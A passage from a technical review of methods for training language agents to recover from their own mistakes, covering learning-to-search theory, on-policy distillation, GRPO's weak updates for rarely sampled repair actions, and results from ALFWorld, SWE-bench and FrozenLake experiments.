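A policy is locally optimal if changing any one of its decisions would not improve its performance. Learned roll-in with reference roll-out can fail to produce such a policy when the reference is poor. Chang and colleagues demonstrate this with another two-decision task, in which the learner first chooses between actions A and B. The two resulting states look identical to the learner, so it acts the same way in both. The reference finishes with a loss of 1 after A and slightly more than 1 after B, so training on its roll-outs leads the learner to choose A.

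Now suppose the learner discovers a second action. After A, this action gives a loss just below 1, slightly better than the reference's action. After B, it gives a loss of zero, so a learner using it could remove almost all of its loss by switching from A to B. Reference roll-outs do not show this, because the reference never uses the second action. Here the learner has a skill that the reference lacks, the reverse of the situation on the narrow road.

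Chang and colleagues' own algorithm, LOLS (Locally Optimal Learning to Search), rolls in with the learner and rolls out with the mixture. Let β now be the probability that the reference does the roll-out, and H the number of decisions. The guarantee is

β × (learner's loss − reference's loss) + (1 − β) × (sum of possible one-decision gains) ≤ H × δ.

The second bracket sums how much the learner could gain at each decision by improving that choice alone. δ measures how far training falls short of the best action in each state. If δ is small and the reference is optimal, the learner cannot beat the reference, so neither term can be negative and both must be small. The learner is then nearly as good as the reference and nearly locally optimal. If the reference is poor, the first term can be strongly negative, so large one-decision gains may remain even when δ is small, but only if the learner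 already outperforms the reference by a wide margin.

The guarantee has limits. δ may stay above zero however much data there is, because the best action when the reference completes the episode may differ from the best action when the learner completes it. Reaching a local optimum by changing one decision at a time can also take exponentially many updates in H. Even a locally optimal policy may fail to recover from mistakes. For example, if restoring a file helps only when the agent also changes what it does two turns later, a policy that does neither may be locally optimal.

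Chang and colleagues tested the combinations on dependency parsing, where a program identifies which other word each word in a sentence depends on. The table gives the percentage of words attached correctly when the learner does the roll-in. The bad reference picks an arbitrary legal action at every step.

| Quality of the reference | Reference roll-out | Mixture roll-out | Learned roll-out |
|---|---|---|---|
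| Optimal | 90.7 | 90.5 | 86.9 |
| Suboptimal | 87.1 | 90.2 | 86.8 |
| Bad | 75.8 | 89.4 | 87.5 |

The mixture barely lowers accuracy when the reference is optimal and raises it a great deal when the reference is bad. The last column does not use the reference, so its spread of 0.7 points roughly indicates the noise. When the bad reference also did the roll-in, accuracy fell to between 65% and 69%. SEARN, which samples a policy at every decision instead of once per roll-out, reached only 63.4% with the bad reference.

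When the learner does both the roll-in and the roll-out, it gets no help from the reference and has to find good endings through its own attempts, which is the reinforcement learning problem. Chang and colleagues consider this a bad choice when a reference is available, because reinforcement learning is much harder. It still worked fairly well for parsing, but the parser had only three possible actions at each step, tried them all and received partial credit for a partly correct sentence. An agent rewarded only for completing a task has none of these advantages.

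### Where current training methods fit

Li and colleagues write the main ways of training language agents as one objective. Each method draws a state s from some distribution and an action a from some source, then changes the policy π to maximise the average of

w(s, a) × log π(a | s),

where w(s, a) is the weight on the action. An optional penalty keeps each update small. The table adds three methods to the earlier comparison of SFT, RL and distillation, and shows which policy, if any, finishes the task to score the action.

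| Method | States come from | Actions come from | Weight | Roll-out that scores the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | teacher | teacher | 1 | none |
| DAgger-style | teacher and agent, mixed turn by turn | teacher | 1 | none |
| AggreVaTe-style takeover | agent up to some turn, then teacher | teacher | 1 | none |
| On-policy distillation | agent | agent | log π_teacher − log π_student | none |
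| AggreVaTeD | mostly agent | agent | advantage when the teacher finishes | teacher |
| Policy gradient | agent | agent | advantage when the agent finishes | agent |

AggreVaTeD is a version of AggreVaTe for neural networks. It weights each action by its advantage, which is how much better the teacher does after that action than it would do on average from the same state. *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (Chang, Brantley and colleagues, 2023) applied AggreVaTeD to language models.

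The AggreVaTe-style takeover that Li and colleagues tested differs from the original AggreVaTe in its training target. In both, the agent acts for a random number of turns and the teacher then completes the task. But Li and colleagues train on the teacher's own action in every state along the way, always with a weight of 1. The teacher can therefore show the agent a repair directly, since its first actions after the takeover may undo the agent's mistake. The method needs no roll-out to find a good action, because the teacher supplies one. The drawback, as in the cliff example, is that a disagreement that ruins the task counts no more than a harmless one.

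The DAgger-style version chooses at random, turn by turn, whether the agent or the teacher acts. Li and colleagues started with the teacher acting on every turn, lowered its share to 80% and then 60%, and kept it there. Even in the last rounds, the chance that the agent takes three given consecutive turns is 0.4³, or 6.4%. The resulting states contain isolated mistakes by the agent more often than long runs of them.

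On-policy distillation also needs no roll-outs, because it scores the agent's tokens by the probability the teacher gives them. If the teacher would restore an overwritten file, it will give the restore command a high probability even when the agent would not be able to continue afterwards. Distillation can therefore encourage a repair that the agent cannot yet use, and it could also lead the agent onto the narrow road.

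Policy gradient methods belong in the learned/learned cell of the LOLS table. Chang, Brantley and colleagues place PPO, a widely used policy gradient algorithm, in that cell, and the same reasoning applies to GRPO. These methods use each sampled trajectory as one roll-out for every action it contains, rather than trying every action in a state. Over many trajectories, an action gains credit if the agent succeeds more often after taking it than it usually does from that state.

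A teacher's roll-outs are useful only if the teacher is good enough. Chang, Brantley and colleagues trained a model to summarise Reddit posts, using its own SFT version as the teacher. A judge model preferred the teacher's summaries to the reference summaries 44% of the time, compared with 49% for the model trained with AggreVaTeD and 54% for the one trained with PPO. These results come from single runs, but they fit the theory that a learner already able to outperform its teacher has little reason to score its actions by how the teacher would finish.

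### One mistake and two possible actions

Suppose a coding agent has overwritten a configuration file, and the tests now fail. It can restore the file or leave the damage and try to work around it. The table gives invented success rates after each action, depending on who finishes the task.

| Who finishes | After restoring the file | After the workaround | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 90% | 10% | 80 points |
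| Current agent | 5% | 3% | 2 points |
| Either, with equal chance | 47.5% | 6.5% | 41 points |

For the same state and the same two actions, choosing the workaround has a cost of 0.8 with the teacher's roll-outs but only 0.02 with the agent's own, so the repair looks nearly worthless when the agent's roll-outs are used.

Such a small difference is also hard to detect. A few roll-outs by the teacher would usually show that restoring the file is better, but the agent would need about 770 roll-outs after each action for the expected difference to reach twice its standard error. If all eight roll-outs in a GRPO group passed through this state and the agent chose between the two actions at random each time, there would be a 72% chance that all eight would fail, and the agent would then learn nothing from the group.

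The agent's low estimate is accurate, because it currently succeeds only 5% of the time after making the repair. If the workaround gave it a 12% chance of success, its own roll-outs would correctly favour the workaround for now. Training on the teacher's roll-outs would teach it to restore the file, which would lower its success rate from this state from 12% to 5% unless it also learned how to continue. The teacher's scores are therefore the better guide if the agent can learn the remaining steps; otherwise, the agent's own scores are better.

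### Choosing a policy to finish the task

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, studied this choice for mathematical reasoning, treating each line of a solution as an action. They use a second policy, the prover, to complete the solution from different points. Their method weights each step by

Q_agent(s, a) + α × A_prover(s, a),

where Q_agent is the agent's chance of success after the step, A_prover is the change the step makes to the prover's chance, and α sets how much the prover counts.

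Using the agent as its own prover gives the same policy gradient update as using the final outcome alone. If the agent is weak, its chance of success is close to zero before and after most steps, so its own advantages provide almost no guidance. A very strong prover can also fail to distinguish good steps from bad ones, because it succeeds after either. If a teacher could finish 99% of the time after either restoring a file or working around it, its roll-outs would give no reason to prefer restoring it. When Setlur and colleagues used the success rates of strong provers as rewards, the resulting policies only rephrased the question, since a strong prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

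A useful prover can be the agent itself, given K attempts and counted as successful if any of them succeeds. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^K. In the example of the overwritten file, this changes the agent's 5% and 3% as follows.

| Attempts (K) | After restoring the file | After the workaround | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3% | 2 points |
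| 4 | 18.5% | 11.5% | 7 points |
| 25 | 72.3% | 53.3% | 19 points |
| 200 | almost 100% | 99.8% | 0.2 points |

The difference is largest at about 25 attempts and almost gone by 200. Setlur and colleagues found a similar pattern when they used provers to guide a search for solutions. With their smallest model, K = 4 worked better than 2 or 32.

They also used reinforcement learning to train Gemma models with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. Adding the prover's advantages raised accuracy by more than 7 percentage points over training on outcomes alone, and training reached the same accuracy with about a sixth as many samples. The best prover for both models was the SFT version of the smaller one, so a prover can be weaker than the policy being trained. According to their analysis, a good prover should succeed much more often after some of the agent's actions than after others. Its ranking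 of those actions should also not conflict too strongly with the agent's own, a condition that the expert on the narrow road fails.

Setlur and colleagues did not measure recovery separately, and a wrong line in a solution does not damage files or databases. Their results support the general claim that the choice of finishing policy changes what an agent learns, but they do not show how much it affects repairs by language agents.

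### What this predicts for outcome-based RL

Outcome-based RL trains the agent in the right states, since they contain its own mistakes. But it scores a repair by how often the current agent goes on to finish the task. If the agent succeeds 5% of the time after restoring a file, that repair scores at most 5 percentage points higher than an action that always fails, even if a better agent would succeed far more often after the same repair.

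RL should therefore improve recovery more when undoing a mistake makes success much more likely. Putting the tomato down returns the ALFWorld agent to a situation it has met many times. If it succeeds 70% of the time from there and 10% of the time while still holding the tomato, RL strongly reinforces putting it down. Restoring a file halfway through an unfamiliar programming task may return the agent to a problem it could not have solved anyway, in which case RL does little to reinforce restoring the file.

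A repair can also become more valuable during training, even if the reward doesn't change. If ordinary coding practice raises the agent's success rate from 5% to 50% after it restores the file, while its success rate after the workaround stays at 3%, the advantage of restoring grows from 2 percentage points to 47. The agent must still try the repair often enough to discover this.

To test the prediction, an experimenter could repair each mistake for the agent before RL and measure how often the agent then finishes the task. RL should first teach the agent to make the repairs after which it already finished often. If the agent improved just as much early on at repairs after which it almost never finished, that would count against the prediction.

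## Why on-policy updates can miss the action that repairs a mistake

Outcome-based RL should reinforce a repair if the agent usually finishes the task afterwards, but the agent has to try the repair first. In ALFWorld, the simulated household, He and colleagues found that after many of the agent's mistakes, two correct actions were enough for it to finish the task more than half the time, but it rarely found those actions itself. Both outcome-based RL and standard on-policy distillation train on what the agent samples, so they do little to reinforce an action it almost never takes.

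### Mistakes that lengthen the shortest solution

Let L(s) be the number of turns in the shortest solution from state s, with L(s) = ∞ if no solution remains. He et al. call an action a pivotal mistake if it increases this number, so that L(sₜ₊₁) > L(sₜ), as when the agent picks up the tomato instead of the egg.

Computing L requires an oracle, a program that reads the full state of the environment and works out the shortest solution. Of the benchmarks that He and colleagues used, only ALFWorld has one, so the diagnosis covers only that benchmark. They ran three Qwen3 models on 140 held-out tasks, with a limit of 30 turns, and checked every action against the oracle.

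| Model | Failed trajectories | Containing a pivotal mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 111 | 72 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 70 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 81 | 48 |
| Total | 262 | 155 |

The first pivotal mistake typically came between turns 8 and 12, and the agents then spent about 20 more turns without recovering. They could see only the last five turns of their history, which may partly explain why they didn't recover.

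The definition of a pivotal mistake leaves out actions that have no effect. *State-OPD* (2026) describes an agent that has to put two CDs in a drawer. It picks up one, tries to pick up the other while still holding the first, and gets the reply "Nothing happens." An agent trained with ordinary on-policy distillation repeated the attempt until it ran out of turns, and it failed all four runs. An agent trained with State-OPD, a modified form of distillation, succeeded in three of four. The failed pickup is not a pivotal mistake because it doesn't change the length of the shortest solution. Loops like this probably account for some of the 107 failures without a pivotal mistake.

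To find out whether the agent could still have succeeded, He and colleagues replayed each of Qwen3-8B's 72 failures from its first pivotal mistake and helped the model in different ways. Qwen3-8B chose all the remaining actions except those the oracle supplied.

| Help given | Success | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 4–13% |
| The agent chooses again at the mistake | 7% | 2–12% |
| The oracle supplies one later action, at a random turn | 17% | 8–28% |
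| The oracle corrects the mistake | 59% | 48–70% |
| The mistake stays, and the oracle supplies the next two actions | 58% | 48–69% |

Letting the agent choose again did not help, so unlucky sampling does not explain these mistakes. Repairing the mistake worked about as well as preventing it. Most of the gain seems to have come from undoing the mistake rather than simply from the agent receiving two correct actions, since supplying a third added only about four percentage points.

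Outcome-based RL should strongly reinforce a repair that raises the agent's own success rate by 50 percentage points, but the agent seldom tries it.

### What distillation changed

He et al. then trained Qwen3-8B for 120 steps with on-policy distillation. The teacher was a copy of the same model whose prompt included advice extracted from the student's earlier rollouts. Failures fell from 79% to 56% of the held-out tasks. Nearly all of the drop came from failures without a pivotal mistake, which fell from 28% to 6%. Failures after a pivotal mistake fell only from 51% to 49%, or from 72 tasks to 69.

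Distillation did improve recovery, although these figures alone would suggest otherwise. When He and colleagues replayed the original 72 mistakes, the best checkpoint from this training run recovered 20% of the time, compared with 8% for the untrained model. The failure counts hide this improvement because they cover partly different tasks. The distilled agent failed again on about seven in ten of the original 72, so at least 19 of its 69 failures came from tasks that the original model had either solved or failed in some other way. An agent that stops going round in circles gets further into its tasks and has more chances to make a pivotal mistake.

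At the turns where the agent originally made its mistake, the median probability of the wrong action fell from 0.999 to below 0.00001. The probability of the action the oracle would have taken remained below 1% at every one of these turns. At a typical turn, then, about 99% of the probability had moved to other actions. Some of those may be as good as the oracle's, since a task can have several shortest solutions.

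This measurement concerns the action that would have avoided the mistake. He and colleagues did not report the probability of the action that would repair it on the next turn, but the same mathematics applies to both actions.

### Why a rare action gets a small update

Suppose the agent chooses one action from a list. It gives each action a score u, called a logit, and the probability of action a is p(a) = exp(uₐ) / Σ exp(u_b), where the sum runs over all the actions. Training samples an action b and gives it a weight w(b). In reinforcement learning the weight is the advantage, and in distillation it is log q(b) − log p(b), where q is the teacher's probability. Let a* be the action that repairs the mistake. He and colleagues derive the average update to the logit of a* as follows.

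1. Raising the log-probability of the sampled action b changes the logit of a* by 1 − p(a*) if b is a*, and by −p(a*) if b is any other action. Training multiplies this change by w(b).
2. The agent samples b with probability p(b), so the expected update is the sum over all b of p(b) × w(b) × (1[b = a*] − p(a*)), where 1[b = a*] is 1 if b is a* and 0 otherwise.
3. This simplifies to p(a*) × (w(a*) − w̄), where w̄ is the mean weight, Σ p(b)w(b).

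The update is therefore proportional to how often the agent already takes the action. Suppose the repairing action a* gets a weight of 1 and every other action gets 0. The mean weight is then p(a*), and the update is p(a*)(1 − p(a*)). At p(a*) = 0.3 the update is 0.21, and at p(a*) = 0.01 it is 0.0099, about 21 times smaller, although the repair is just as valuable in both cases.

In practice, the agent usually gets no signal about the rare action. Eight samples include an action with probability 0.01 only 8% of the time (1 − 0.99⁸), compared with 94% for an action with probability 0.3. Progress is also slowest at the start. If the agent has only two actions and follows the expected update exactly, raising the rare action's probability from 1% to 30% takes about six times as long as raising it from 30% to 90%. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes the same weakness in REINFORCE,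 the simplest policy gradient algorithm, and notes that the best action may be among those it hardly updates.

GRPO reduces the problem somewhat because it divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, which is small when successes are rare. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) derives a gradient that scales with √(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of success, so the update at p = 0.3 is only 4.6 times the update at p = 0.01. But this assumes the group is large enough to contain some successes. With groups of eight, the ratio is about 16, because 92% of groups at p = 0.01 have no example of the rare action.

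Distillation can learn without a successful attempt, but it still depends on which actions the student samples. Standard on-policy distillation minimises the reverse KL divergence, Σ p(a) log(p(a)/q(a)), which averages over the student's actions. When the student rarely takes an action a* that the teacher favours, the weight log q(a*) − log p(a*) is large, but it grows much more slowly than p(a*) shrinks, so the average update is small. The forward KL divergence, Σ q(a) log(q(a)/p(a)), averages over the teacher's actions, and its update to the logit of a* is q(a*) − p(a*). *D²-OPD* (2026) notes that this update does not vanish for actions that are rare under the student. The table compares the two updates when there are two actions and the teacher gives a* a probability of 80%.

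| Student's probability of a* | Reward for a* only | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.21 | 0.47 | 0.50 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.059 | 0.79 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.80 |

A developer can scale each loss up or down, so updates are best compared within a column. As the repair becomes rarer, the update shrinks towards zero in the reward and reverse KL columns and grows in the forward KL column.

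*Adaptive-Policy Distillation* (2026) derives the same result for reverse KL but notes that the formula describes only how fast the student learns from one state. The best solution is still to match the teacher, and the student may learn the action through training on other states.

Something like this probably happened in the distillation run. Before training, the alternatives to the mistake typically had a combined probability of about 0.001, so removing the mistake could have multiplied their probabilities by about a thousand on average. The median probability of the correct action rose much more, by a factor of about ten billion. The rest of the increase may have come from suppressing other wrong actions one after another, or from training on similar turns elsewhere. Even after this increase, the correct action was too rare to appear in most groups of eight.

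The small update may not be the only reason the correct action stayed rare. The teacher was the same model with some advice, and it may also have given the correct action a low probability, q(a*). If so, minimizing KL in either direction will not teach the student to take that action. He and colleagues do not report the teacher's probability for these actions, so the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

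### When every attempt fails

When every rollout in a GRPO group fails, all the advantages are zero, even if some attempts came close to succeeding. An agent that makes the same mistake on nearly every attempt and rarely repairs it produces many groups like this.

Yang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, calculate how long it can take to get out of this situation. Suppose a task requires H correct actions in a row, the agent takes each with probability ε, and there are no turns to spare. If the policy doesn't change, the expected number of groups of G rollouts needed to see one success is

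1 / (1 − (1 − εᴴ)ᴳ).

If an agent must take five correct actions and chooses each with probability ε = 0.3, it needs an average of about 52 groups of eight attempts to get its first success. If a mistake adds two more required actions, and the agent has exactly enough turns for them, the average rises to about 570 groups. These figures assume that the policy stays fixed. In practice, successes on other tasks change it, and that may be how the agent eventually learns.

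Groups without a signal are common when small agents start training. In *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents*, Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld with GRPO. At first, nearly all rollouts had an advantage close to zero, and after 150 iterations about 55% still did. Rollouts with zero advantage also weaken the signal from the others, because the gradient is averaged over the whole batch. In another agent's GRPO run, *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that such rollouts made up about 40% of the batch, which shrinks the average gradient to about 60% of what the informative rollouts alone would give.

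Yang and colleagues propose ranking failed rollouts by how much of the environment they explored. When every rollout in a group fails, each gets a score equal to the share of its turns that produced an observation new to that rollout. Training then favours the rollouts with above-average scores. With Qwen2.5-1.5B on ALFWorld, this raised GRPO's success rate from 72.8% to 74.5%, a gain smaller than the variation between training runs. It raised the success rate of GiGPO, which also compares actions taken from the same state, from 86.7% to 92.2%. Replacing the scores with random numbers lowered GiGPO's success rate to 83.6%, so giving failed rollouts different scores is not enough by itself.

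Exploration predicts recovery only roughly, though. Yang and colleagues gave 25 more turns to each rollout in 246 pairs of failed rollouts. The rollouts that had explored more than their partners then succeeded 4.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the others, a difference that could easily be chance. The exploration score can also undervalue a repair, because it gives no credit for an action that returns the agent to an observation it has already seen.

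Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Every Rollout Fails*, used a stronger model to produce successes in failed groups. The stronger model takes over one failed rollout at a chosen turn, acts for a short stretch, and hands control back to the agent. Training reinforces that stretch if the agent then succeeds. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, GRPO raised the share that a version of Qwen3-8B resolved from 11.2% to 15.9%, and adding the stronger model's help in failed groups raised it to 25.7%. Of the training tasks the model initially failed, it solved 8.1% after GRPO alone and 18.9% after the combined method. The stronger model brings in knowledge that GRPO alone does not provide, so not all of the gain comes from using the failed groups.

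Hou and colleagues also tried having the stronger model, instead of the agent, finish the task to score each stretch. The agent resolved 26.2% of the issues, about the same as before, but training needed four times as many turns from the stronger model. The experiment leaves open whether the choice of model would matter more for stretches that the agent could not build on.

### When training penalises a repair

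In a group with some successes, GRPO penalises every action in the failed rollouts, including repairs. If the agent puts the tomato down, takes the egg and then runs out of turns, training makes it less likely to put the tomato down next time.

Wang and colleagues measured how often GRPO discards progress of this kind. They defined milestones, such as picking up an object or heating it, and found that 39–47% of rollouts during training reached at least one milestone but did not complete the task. These rollouts received a reward of zero, the same as rollouts that achieved nothing. They had no effect if every rollout in their group failed, and if some succeeded, GRPO penalized the actions that had made the progress.

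The same action in the same state can therefore receive opposite signals in different rollouts. At the peak, this happened to more than 40% of the state–action pairs that appeared in several rollouts. Wang and colleagues call this credit misattribution, but some disagreement is normal, since an action that leads to success 60% of the time should receive positive signals in some rollouts and negative in others. Averaging over enough rollouts gives the right signal, but with only a few per task, the noise can easily hide the benefit of a repair.

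The BEACON method divides each rollout into segments that end at milestones. Every action in a completed segment earns a reward, which shrinks by 5% for each turn further from the milestone. BEACON subtracts the average reward per turn among rollouts that reached the same milestone, then adds the result to the usual GRPO advantage. An early action can therefore earn credit even if the agent fails much later.

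With Qwen2.5-1.5B, BEACON raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 72.8% under GRPO to 91.4%, and on the longest tasks from 53.5% to 92.9%. The share of rollouts with almost no advantage fell to about 10%. These results come from a single random seed, but the differences are large. The milestone rewards cannot replace the final reward. When Wang and colleagues removed the advantage based on the whole task, success on ALFWorld fell to 23.4%. They attribute this drop to the agent reaching milestones in ways that later made the task fail.

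BEACON should help with repairs that lead to a milestone, because they earn a reward even if the task fails later. It does less to distinguish a repair from the mistake it fixes. If the agent makes a mistake five turns before a milestone and repairs it on the next turn, the two actions earn 77% and 81% of the full reward. Wang and colleagues did not test recovery separately. BEACON also depends on a program that can recognise milestones, and a program that counted any pickup as progress would reward taking the tomato.

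None of these changes to the reward helps with a repair that the agent never samples.

### Training on repairs the agent would not have written

PivotOPD, the method that He and colleagues propose, adds two kinds of distillation to GRPO-style training. It works in four steps.

1. A larger model reads each finished rollout, along with its outcome. It picks a few turns where the agent may have gone wrong and names a better action for each. If the agent took a different action, PivotOPD treats the turn as a pivotal mistake.
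2. A frozen copy of the student receives the better action as a hint and scores the response that the student actually wrote. Using reverse KL, training lowers the probability of the parts that the hinted copy finds unlikely.
3. The larger model then looks at the state after the mistake and names a recovery action. With this action as a hint, the frozen copy writes a new response that ends in the recovery action. The student learns to write the response without seeing the hint, using forward KL.
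4. To train on a second recovery turn, PivotOPD replays the rollout in a copy of the environment, carries out the recovery action and repeats step 3 from the resulting state.

The second step, preventive distillation, uses reverse KL because the student makes the mistake often enough to provide plenty of samples to learn from. The third step uses forward KL because the student almost never writes the repair on its own. The actual update is an approximation that limits the weight on each token, but it still depends mainly on how likely the hinted copy is to choose the repair.

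Recovery distillation resembles DAgger, except that the larger model supplies only the name of the action and a copy of the student writes the reasoning. This keeps the training text close to what the student would normally write.

The larger model doesn't need an oracle, but it can pick the wrong turn or propose a bad action, which the student then learns. In 78% of failed ALFWorld rollouts, at least one of the turns it picked was within one turn of the first pivotal mistake, compared with about 31% for random picks.

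Supplying two recovery turns during training worked best on ALFWorld, while one was enough for shopping on a simulated website and for answering questions with a search engine. He et al. explain why a second turn can help. Suppose a repair takes three specific actions and the student chooses each with a probability of at most 10%. It then completes the repair at most 0.1% of the time, but if training supplies the first two actions, it completes the repair up to 10% of the time. Supplying two turns nearly doubled the training time per step compared with GRPO, because the second turn requires replaying the environment. Supplying one turn added 12%.

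### How often the trained agents recovered

He and colleagues measured recovery by starting each policy eight times from each of the 72 pivotal mistakes the untrained Qwen3-8B made, and letting it use the rest of the 30 turns. The table also shows the number of mistakes from which each trained policy recovered more often than the untrained model, and the number from which it recovered less often.

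| Policy | Recovery rate | More often | Less often |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 8.3% | – | – |
| On-policy distillation | 20.3% | 20 | 4 |
| PivotOPD without recovery distillation | 45.8% | 47 | 6 |
| PivotOPD | 72.7% | 60 | 0 |

Adding recovery distillation raised the recovery rate by 27 percentage points. This is good evidence that training directly on repairs works. However, the comparison has no matching test that starts from states without a mistake, so some of the gain may come from the agent improving overall.

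There is no recovery rate for GRPO alone. The version without recovery distillation includes both GRPO-style training and preventive distillation, so the contribution of each to its 45.8% is unknown. The 20.3% comes from a run in which the teacher was a copy of the student, so it does not represent on-policy distillation in general. With the same student but a much larger teacher, TurnOPD reached 61.5% overall success on ALFWorld, against 46.7% for the self-distillation method. He and colleagues did not measure TurnOPD's recovery rate.

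They tested the parts of PivotOPD on a smaller student, Qwen3-1.7B, using overall success on ALFWorld.

| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Full PivotOPD | 73.7% |
| Preventive distillation only | 72.5% |
| Hints that do not name the correct action | 71.9% |
| Recovery distillation only | 64.7% |
| Reverse KL for recovery | 64.5% |
| Hints at random turns | 62.6% |

Switching recovery distillation from forward to reverse KL lowered overall success by nine percentage points, as one would expect from the vanishing update. Removing recovery distillation entirely lowered it by only about one point, which could be variation among three random seeds, although the experimenters also made the preventive signal 100 times stronger in that version. On the 8B student, removing recovery distillation had a much larger effect on the recovery rate. The two students differ in size, so the comparison is loose,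 but overall success can change little even when recovery changes a lot, because an agent that seldom makes a pivotal mistake has few chances to repair one.

He and colleagues also applied PivotOPD to software engineering, with a student and a larger teacher from the Nemotron family. It raised the share of SWE-bench Verified issues resolved by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 0.2 for on-policy distillation from the same teacher. This gain is not evidence about recovery, because the software experiment used only preventive distillation. Software tasks are long and slow to replay, so the teacher examined only the agent's final action in a failed attempt, which left no later turns on which to train a repair.

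## Comparing agents before and after reinforcement learning from the same mistakes

Outcome-based RL reinforces only the repairs that an agent tries, so it could raise the success rate while leaving recovery almost unchanged. Zhu and colleagues tested this by putting a model and its RL-trained version in the same states. Just after a mistake, the trained version usually chose better actions and finished more tasks. In ordinary states, its actions were slightly worse on average than before training.

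### The tasks and the models

Zhu and colleagues trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, mainly with GRPO and with 16 attempts per task. They used four main benchmarks:

- In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a grid to reach a goal without falling into a hole. It has 70 moves.
- In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, sees which unit tests fail and can revise the program, with up to 10 submissions.
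- In BFCL, it carries out requests by calling software functions, with up to 24 turns.
- In InterCode-SQL, it answers questions by querying a database, with up to 10 turns.

The comparison of single actions covered only FrozenLake and DeepCoder-MT, where a program can score an action reliably. It used Qwen3-4B before and after GRPO.

### Scoring one action at a time

In each state, Zhu and colleagues sampled 16 actions from the untrained model and 16 from the RL model, then compared the average scores. Half of the states came from each model's trajectories. Using only one model's trajectories would have favoured the model that usually reaches those states.

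The FrozenLake score is the optimal action value, Q*(s, a). This is the discounted reward the agent would get by taking action a in state s and then following the best route within its remaining turns. A program can calculate it exactly because every move in this version of the game has a fixed, known result. The discount is 0.95 per turn, so moving one step farther from the goal and having to reverse it typically multiplies the value by 0.95², or about 0.90. A move that puts the goal out of reach scores zero.

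In learning-to-search terms, Q* is the value of a roll-out by a perfect reference policy. It measures how good the position is after a move, whether or not the agent could make use of it. An agent that takes a longer route because it can follow it more reliably will therefore score lower.

In DeepCoder-MT, a submitted program's score is the share of unit tests it passes. A lower score does not always mean a worse decision, because the score ignores everything that happens afterwards. A rough draft that reveals which tests fail gets a low score even if it leads to a correct program on the next turn.

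To create mistakes in FrozenLake, the experimenters stopped a trajectory at a random point and made a random move. They kept the resulting state if the move lengthened the shortest path to the goal, which is also how He and colleagues define a pivotal mistake. In DeepCoder-MT, they had a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, alter the program at a random point and kept the altered version if it passed fewer tests. Zhu and colleagues describe both procedures as proxies for real errors.

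| Measure | FrozenLake | DeepCoder-MT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary states where the RL model's actions scored higher | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| States after an inserted mistake where they scored higher | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Untrained model's success when continuing after the mistake | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| RL model's success when continuing after the mistake | 51.3% | 38.5% |

The RL model's share in ordinary states could be below 50% because of ties, but its average score there was no higher either, so general improvement is unlikely to explain the reversal after mistakes. There are no comparable success rates for ordinary states to set against those in the last two rows, so general improvement may explain some of those gains of 12.7 and 15.6 percentage points.

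Some of the ordinary states also follow a mistake, because both models make mistakes of their own. If the RL model handles those states better too, its actions in states without a mistake must be somewhat worse than the first row suggests.

The RL model's actions scored below the untrained model's early in a trajectory and above them later. This fits an improvement in recovery, because later states contain more past errors. But later states also have longer transcripts, and RL gives a model practice at acting on long transcripts. If the inserted mistakes tended to come later than the ordinary states, that practice could explain part of the reversal. Comparing ordinary states with inserted-mistake states at the same turn would show whether it does.

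Zhu and colleagues also tested errors that the models had made themselves. They collected 191 BFCL transcripts that ended in a failed function call, 100 from the untrained model and 91 from the RL model, and had both models take one action after each transcript. The RL model corrected 41.4% of the calls (79) and the untrained model 27.2% (52). If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 5 to 24 percentage points. In one case, the RL model removed an argument that the function did not accept. The test covered only visible failures, and correcting the call is only one step towards finishing the task.

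### More turns help the trained model more

Pass@(K,T), a measure that Zhai, Yan and colleagues introduced in 2026, is the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of K independent attempts of at most T turns each. Raising K gives the agent more fresh starts, and raising T gives it more turns to repair mistakes within an attempt.

Researchers can estimate the effect of K without repeating the whole experiment many times. If c of n recorded attempts succeeded, the chance that a random selection of K of them includes a success is

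1 − C(n − c, K) / C(n, K),

where C(n, K) is the number of ways to choose K attempts from n. With 2 successes in 16 attempts, the estimate for K = 8 is about 77%.

The RL models stayed ahead of the untrained ones as the number of attempts (K) rose to 128. Limiting the number of turns had a very different effect. The table shows Qwen3-4B's success rates at K = 8 with a quarter of the usual turns and with all of them.

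| Benchmark | Untrained, quarter of turns | RL, quarter of turns | Untrained, all turns | RL, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 30.3% | 28.7% | 61.6% | 72.4% |
| DeepCoder-MT | 34.0% | 29.2% | 48.3% | 59.0% |
| BFCL | 3.0% | 2.5% | 26.4% | 30.2% |
| InterCode-SQL | 23.1% | 23.1% | 33.5% | 46.0% |

When the agents had only a quarter of the turns, RL gave no advantage on any of the four benchmarks. The larger Qwen3-8B did worse after RL on all four, and its success rate on DeepCoder-MT fell by 11.3 percentage points. Some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks are impossible in so few turns, but both models were still far below the highest possible score. Every DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL task can in principle be solved in a single turn.

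A policy that makes more mistakes but repairs more of them would produce this pattern. Suppose a task needs 10 correct steps. One policy makes a mistake on 10% of steps and repairs 30% of its mistakes, while another makes a mistake on 15% and repairs 80%. If there are only 10 turns, any mistake causes failure, so the first policy succeeds 0.9¹⁰ = 35% of the time and the second 0.85¹⁰ = 20%. If there is always enough time for repairs, and the repairs themselves go smoothly, only unrepaired mistakes cause failure. These occur on 7% of the first policy's steps and 3% of the second's, so the success rates become 0.93¹⁰ = 48% and 0.97¹⁰ = 74%.

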